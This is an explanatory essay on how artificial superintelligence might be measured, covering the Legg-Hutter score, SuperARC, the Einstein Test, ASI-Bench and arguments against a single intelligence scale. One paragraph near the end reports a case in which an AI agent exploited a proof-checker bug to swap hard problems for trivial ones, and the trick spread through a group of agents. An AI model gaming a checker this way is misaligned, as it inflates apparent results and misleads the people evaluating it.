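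Every extra bit in an environment's program halves its weight. A 10-bit program gives a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program gives about one in a million. Legg and Hutter base this preference for simplicity on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They find the same principle in Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which the candidate continues a series of shapes and the right answer follows the simplest pattern. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without it, it is unclear why success in a simple environment should count for more than success in a complicated one.

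A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score by definition. It treats every computable environment as a possible explanation of what it has observed, gives simpler ones a higher initial probability, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. A specialised agent may still beat it in a particular environment.

### Why nobody can calculate the score

No computer could run AIXI, and nobody can calculate an agent's exact Legg-Hutter score either. The score covers infinitely many environments and, more fundamentally, no program can calculate K.

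To see why, suppose a calculator program could work out K for any text. A second program could use it to go through all texts, shortest first, and print the first one whose K is more than a million bits. If the calculator took up 100,000 bits, the second program would be only slightly longer. But it would print a text that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so the calculator cannot exist. The same argument rules out a larger calculator if we replace the million with a large enough number.

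An examiner can still find upper limits for K by running short programs and checking whether they print the text. But some programs will still be running after a year, and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever print it. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) call the measure "only asymptotically computable" and accept that building a practical test from it is not straightforward.

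The score also depends on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language the examiner uses to measure K. A language with a built-in command for chess makes chess a very simple environment. Any general-purpose language can imitate any other with an interpreter of fixed length, so switching languages changes K by a limited amount. Theorists often ignore this difference, but a 100-bit interpreter can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

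Suppose one agent earns rewards only in a chess environment and another earns equal rewards only in a driving environment. If chess takes 50 bits to describe on one machine and driving takes 60, the chess player's score is about a thousand times the driver's. On a machine where these lengths are reversed, the driver leads by the same factor. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, concede that the choice of machine may matter in practice. They also mention the objection that average performance over all computable worlds is the wrong goal for systems that must be useful in ours. An examiner could count only tasks that interest people now or will in the future, but someone would have to decide which tasks those are.

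### How much of the score lies above people

Even if we could calculate the scores, a superintelligence might score only slightly higher than a very good human, though this is an inference from the formula and not an established result. One environment with a 10-bit program has as much weight as about 10^27 environments with 100-bit programs. If the rules of Go took 1,000 bits, playing Go would have a weight of about 1 in 10^301, so AlphaGo's lead over the best people would add practically nothing to its score. In many of the simplest environments, such as the one with the left button, people could probably get the full reward, which no agent can exceed.

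There are far more long programs than short ones, so as length increases, the combined weight of programs falls much more slowly than the weight of each one. But all the weights add up to at most 1, so some finite list of environments accounts for 99 percent of the total. If people could get the full reward in every environment on that list, a superintelligence could outscore them by at most 1 percent of the total. We don't know whether people could do this, because the list might be enormous and nobody can calculate the weights.

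A more intelligent agent doesn't always score higher in a complicated environment. If the environment gives a reward only for entering a random 100-digit password, a superintelligence has to guess, as any other agent would.

Exact scores would still rank the agents correctly if the lead were small. But an examiner who estimated the scores by drawing environments at random, in proportion to their weight, would struggle to detect a small lead. If people failed in only one of every million environments drawn and a superintelligence in none, the examiner would need to draw nearly 8 million environments for each agent to tell them apart. Giving every level of complexity the same weight would leave more room for scores above the human level, but it would abandon the reason for the original weights.

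### SuperARC

SuperARC, a test that a team at King's College London introduced in April 2025, applies the same theory to tasks that examiners can run. The test defines intelligence in terms of compression (King's College London, *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence*, 2025). A system has to find a short description of some data that both reproduces it and predicts what comes next.

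A program can reproduce the sequence 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 by listing the five numbers, but such a list does not predict the next one. A program that squares each whole number in turn also reproduces the sequence, gives 36 as the next number, and stays the same length however far the sequence continues.

An examiner can set tasks of this kind even if no person can solve them. She writes a program, runs it and shows the system only part of the output, so she already knows the correct continuation. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 version of SuperARC that generates tasks at different levels of complexity, and they think such tests could avoid saturation and continue into the superhuman range. The levels can only be approximate, because a shorter program than the examiner's may produce the same output. A system that found one would have improved on the examiner's answer, and anyone could confirm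 this by running its program.

In 2025 the team tested versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and other language models. The models generally wrote only programs that printed the original data back. Newer versions sometimes did worse than older ones. The team took this as a sign that developers were optimising for tests designed around people. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who has long criticised language models, concluded that they were not moving towards real intelligence.

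But the results could also mean that SuperARC fails to measure much of what makes a system capable. By 2026, GPT-6 Astra was settling conjectures by Erdős, which is hard to explain if systems of this kind can't reason abstractly. Astra's success shows that Marcus's conclusion was premature, though it doesn't show that the scores in the 2025 experiment were wrong, because Astra is newer than the models tested.

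Compression and prediction are connected, so a system that could compress a hospital's records as far as possible would also be very good at predicting them. But skill with short sequences does not necessarily carry over to medical records. Acting well requires planning as well as prediction. AIXI, for example, has to decide when to give up a reward now for a larger one later and when to look for more information. A system could predict illnesses well and still be bad at choosing which test to order.

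Some sequences also come from short programs that cryptographers designed to produce random-looking output. A system that continued one of these sequences would have broken a cipher. That would be remarkable, but it would be poor evidence of the system's judgment in politics or medicine.

### Rediscovering relativity

A high score on an ordinary benchmark may come from recombining ideas that people have already had. To test for new ideas, an examiner could give a system only the knowledge available at an earlier date and see whether it finds a theory that people discovered later. In 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed asking whether an AI system could arrive at general relativity with the information Einstein had in the early 1900s. He said that the systems of 2025 clearly could not.

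Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025), in *The Einstein Test*, propose a procedure for such a test, with special relativity as their example:

1. The developers describe their system and how they will train it, and a committee checks that nothing in the training favours a particular answer.
2. The committee reveals which discovery the test will use.
3. The committee collects the knowledge available before the discovery, which for special relativity means before 1905.
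4. The developers train the system on this material.
5. The system receives questions that were open at the time, in words that give no hint of the answer or even that one exists.
6. A separate team supplies the results of any experiment the system asks for, if people of the period could have carried it out at a reasonable cost.

The system passes if its ideas are equivalent to the historical theory or include it. It fails if its answer is wrong or incomplete, or if it gives up.

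A system that passed would have equalled Einstein on this problem, which is an extraordinary but still human level. Benrimoh and colleagues claim only that a pass shows a system at least matches the greatest human insights and so has the potential to surpass them.

The test could in principle measure somewhat further. Physicists now know what came after 1905, so they could recognise a system that went straight on to general relativity, which took Einstein another ten years, and then to quantum mechanics. Similarly, an exam meant for 17-year-olds separated gifted 12-year-olds. But the test also has a ceiling, because physicists could not use their present knowledge to mark discoveries that nobody has made yet.

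Keeping later knowledge out would be difficult. Today's leading models were all trained on text about relativity, so developers would have to train a new one from scratch. A modern introduction to an old book could reveal the theory, as could a document with the wrong date. The test questions could also reveal part of it. Asking why every observer measures the same speed of light, for example, would reveal one of the two principles on which Einstein based special relativity. Benrimoh and colleagues want historians of science to reconstruct the questions people were asking before the discovery, but the historians also know the answer and could hint at it in their wording.

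A failure would also be hard to interpret. Benrimoh and colleagues point out that far less data was available in earlier periods, so a system that failed might still make such discoveries if trained on everything known today. Genewein and colleagues consider a more extreme case, a modern model trained on the usual amount of text but with only pre-Newtonian scientific knowledge. They think the model would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the concept of universal gravitation. No person of that time could have done it either, so this failure would not show that the model was less able than people.

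Benrimoh and colleagues restrict the test to physics and mathematics for now, because experts in those fields can check whether two theories are equivalent. They also leave out discoveries that depended mainly on luck, such as penicillin. They would find even one pass remarkable, and five or ten extraordinary, but ten passes would show breadth only within two subjects. In a later stage, the successful systems would train on all current knowledge and work on unsolved problems, including political and medical ones. Examiners would again have trouble marking the answers to these problems.

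### ASI-Bench

*ASI-BENCH* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), where "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence, covers more fields. It contains 60 research projects in 11 fields, including mathematics, astronomy, medicine and robotics. More than 40 experts selected the projects from more than 1,300 ideas and spent over 31,000 hours building the set.

A system attempts each project at four levels of guidance. In one project, it has to predict how a two-dimensional physical system will develop. At level B1, it gets the governing equation and a procedure for solving it. At B2, it gets only the type of equation and the kind of method to use. At B3, it gets the goal and the observations and has to work out the rest. B4 adds irrelevant information to B3. The scoring is the same at all four levels.

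Zhou and colleagues tested 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. The table gives some of their scores out of 100:

| Model | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, "ultra" setting | 71.8 | 49.6 | 51.6 | 50.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 (a single run) | 72.3 | 45.8 | 40.7 | 42.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.0 | 30.8 | 30.3 | 27.3 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro, run in MiMo Code | 27.7 | 11.3 | 11.5 | 14.1 |
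| Average of all 18 combinations | 50.9 | 29.1 | 26.6 | 27.0 |

The average score fell by 21.8 points when the systems were not given the detailed procedure, and by only another 2.5 when they were not given the name of the method either. Their main difficulty was therefore turning a method into a working procedure. The scores also depend on the software used to run the model. MiMo V2.5 Pro averaged 16.2 over the four levels in MiMo Code and 23.3 in Claude Code.

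The best B3 score was 51.6, so the benchmark can still distinguish much better systems from the 18 tested, which did not include GPT-6 Astra. But even a full score would show less than the benchmark's name suggests. The experts prepared and checked a reference solution for each project, so a system with full marks at B3 would have done, without guidance, research that specialists can already do. This would be strong evidence of superhuman breadth, but not of ability beyond that of the specialists in any of the 11 fields. If the scoring rewards closeness to the reference, a system with a more accurate model than the reference might even lose marks.

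*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* uses a formula with a similar ceiling. It scores ten abilities, such as planning and memory, from 0 to 1 and combines the scores into one index. A score of 1 can represent the performance of a team of experts. If that team completes 100 tasks a day, a system that completes 100 and one that completes 10,000 both score 1.

### Tens of thousands of experts for ten years

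Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard. They say a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and it should need no more than about a tenth of the time. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because with newer technology they might build a superintelligence first and have it solve the problem.

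If 20,000 experts worked 2,000 hours a year for ten years at $150 an hour, the human side of this comparison would cost $60 billion for each problem. The examiner would also have to keep knowledge from after 2010 away from both the machine and the experts, who would have to forget everything they had learned since then. Genewein and colleagues admit that their definition would lead to "completely impractical benchmarks".

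Genewein and colleagues mention another definition, under which a system is superintelligent if it performs practically as well alone as it does with the help of a large group of people. This would be cheaper to test, but the test only works on tasks where there is room to improve. A calculator, for example, would pass if the task were adding up a restaurant bill, because 10,000 accountants couldn't help it do better. They decided against this definition, partly because it might set the bar even higher.

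Genewein and colleagues list evaluation among the possible bottlenecks on the way to superintelligence. Developers improve a system by measuring which changes make it better, so progress could stall if no measure worked above the human level. They consider designing a finite, practical benchmark of general superhuman intelligence an unsolved problem. One approach is to automate the creation of tests, for example by having AI systems compete or set problems for one another. Another is to use open-ended goals such as scientific progress, but useful feedback on these is rare and noisy.

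More able systems are also more likely to find faults in a test. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. An examiner who looked only at the number of accepted proofs could have concluded that the agents had become much better at mathematics.

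12 Grams of Carbon's *Measuring ASI* proposes that the AI system set an exam for people. Human experts must be unable to answer the questions but able to check the answers. The author later added that the system must also be able to solve its own exam without the answer key. Otherwise it could multiply two secret prime numbers and ask people for the factors. When the author tried the idea on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, both relied on such secrets, including a hidden sentence that people had to guess.

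The author thinks that any system able to write such an exam would obviously be superintelligent. But the exam would consist of problems people haven't solved, along with their solutions, so it could show superhuman ability only in fields where people can check the answers.

### Whether abilities fit on one scale

A single score for general ability also requires a decision about how much each ability counts. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that every such decision is arbitrary. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they see no objective way to list all the kinds of goals and environments and weigh them against one another. If one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another, about as plausible, will give a very different number.

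They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. When abilities are this uneven, the ranking can depend on how they are weighted. Suppose one system scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in persuasion, and another scores 60 and 55. If the two subjects count equally, the first system leads by 60 to 57.5. If persuasion counts twice as much as mathematics, the second leads by 56.7 to 50. Legg and Hutter tried to avoid choosing weights by deriving them from simplicity, but the weights still depend on which reference machine is chosen.

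The objection has less force when one agent is better than another at everything, because any reasonable set of weights then gives the better agent the higher score. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would come close to being better than people at everything. Examiners could recognise it without an overall scale if they had a test in each field that could show its lead. They would need agreed weights mainly to compare one superhuman system with another.

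Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such an all-round superintelligence is much less likely than a system that is far better than people at some things and worse at others. They also warn against using a single kind of task to judge general ability, so an excellent IQ score isn't enough to establish it and a bizarre mistake isn't enough to rule it out. If they are right about how AI will develop, a system could transform mathematics and medicine and still not meet Bostrom's definition because it was worse than people in several other fields.
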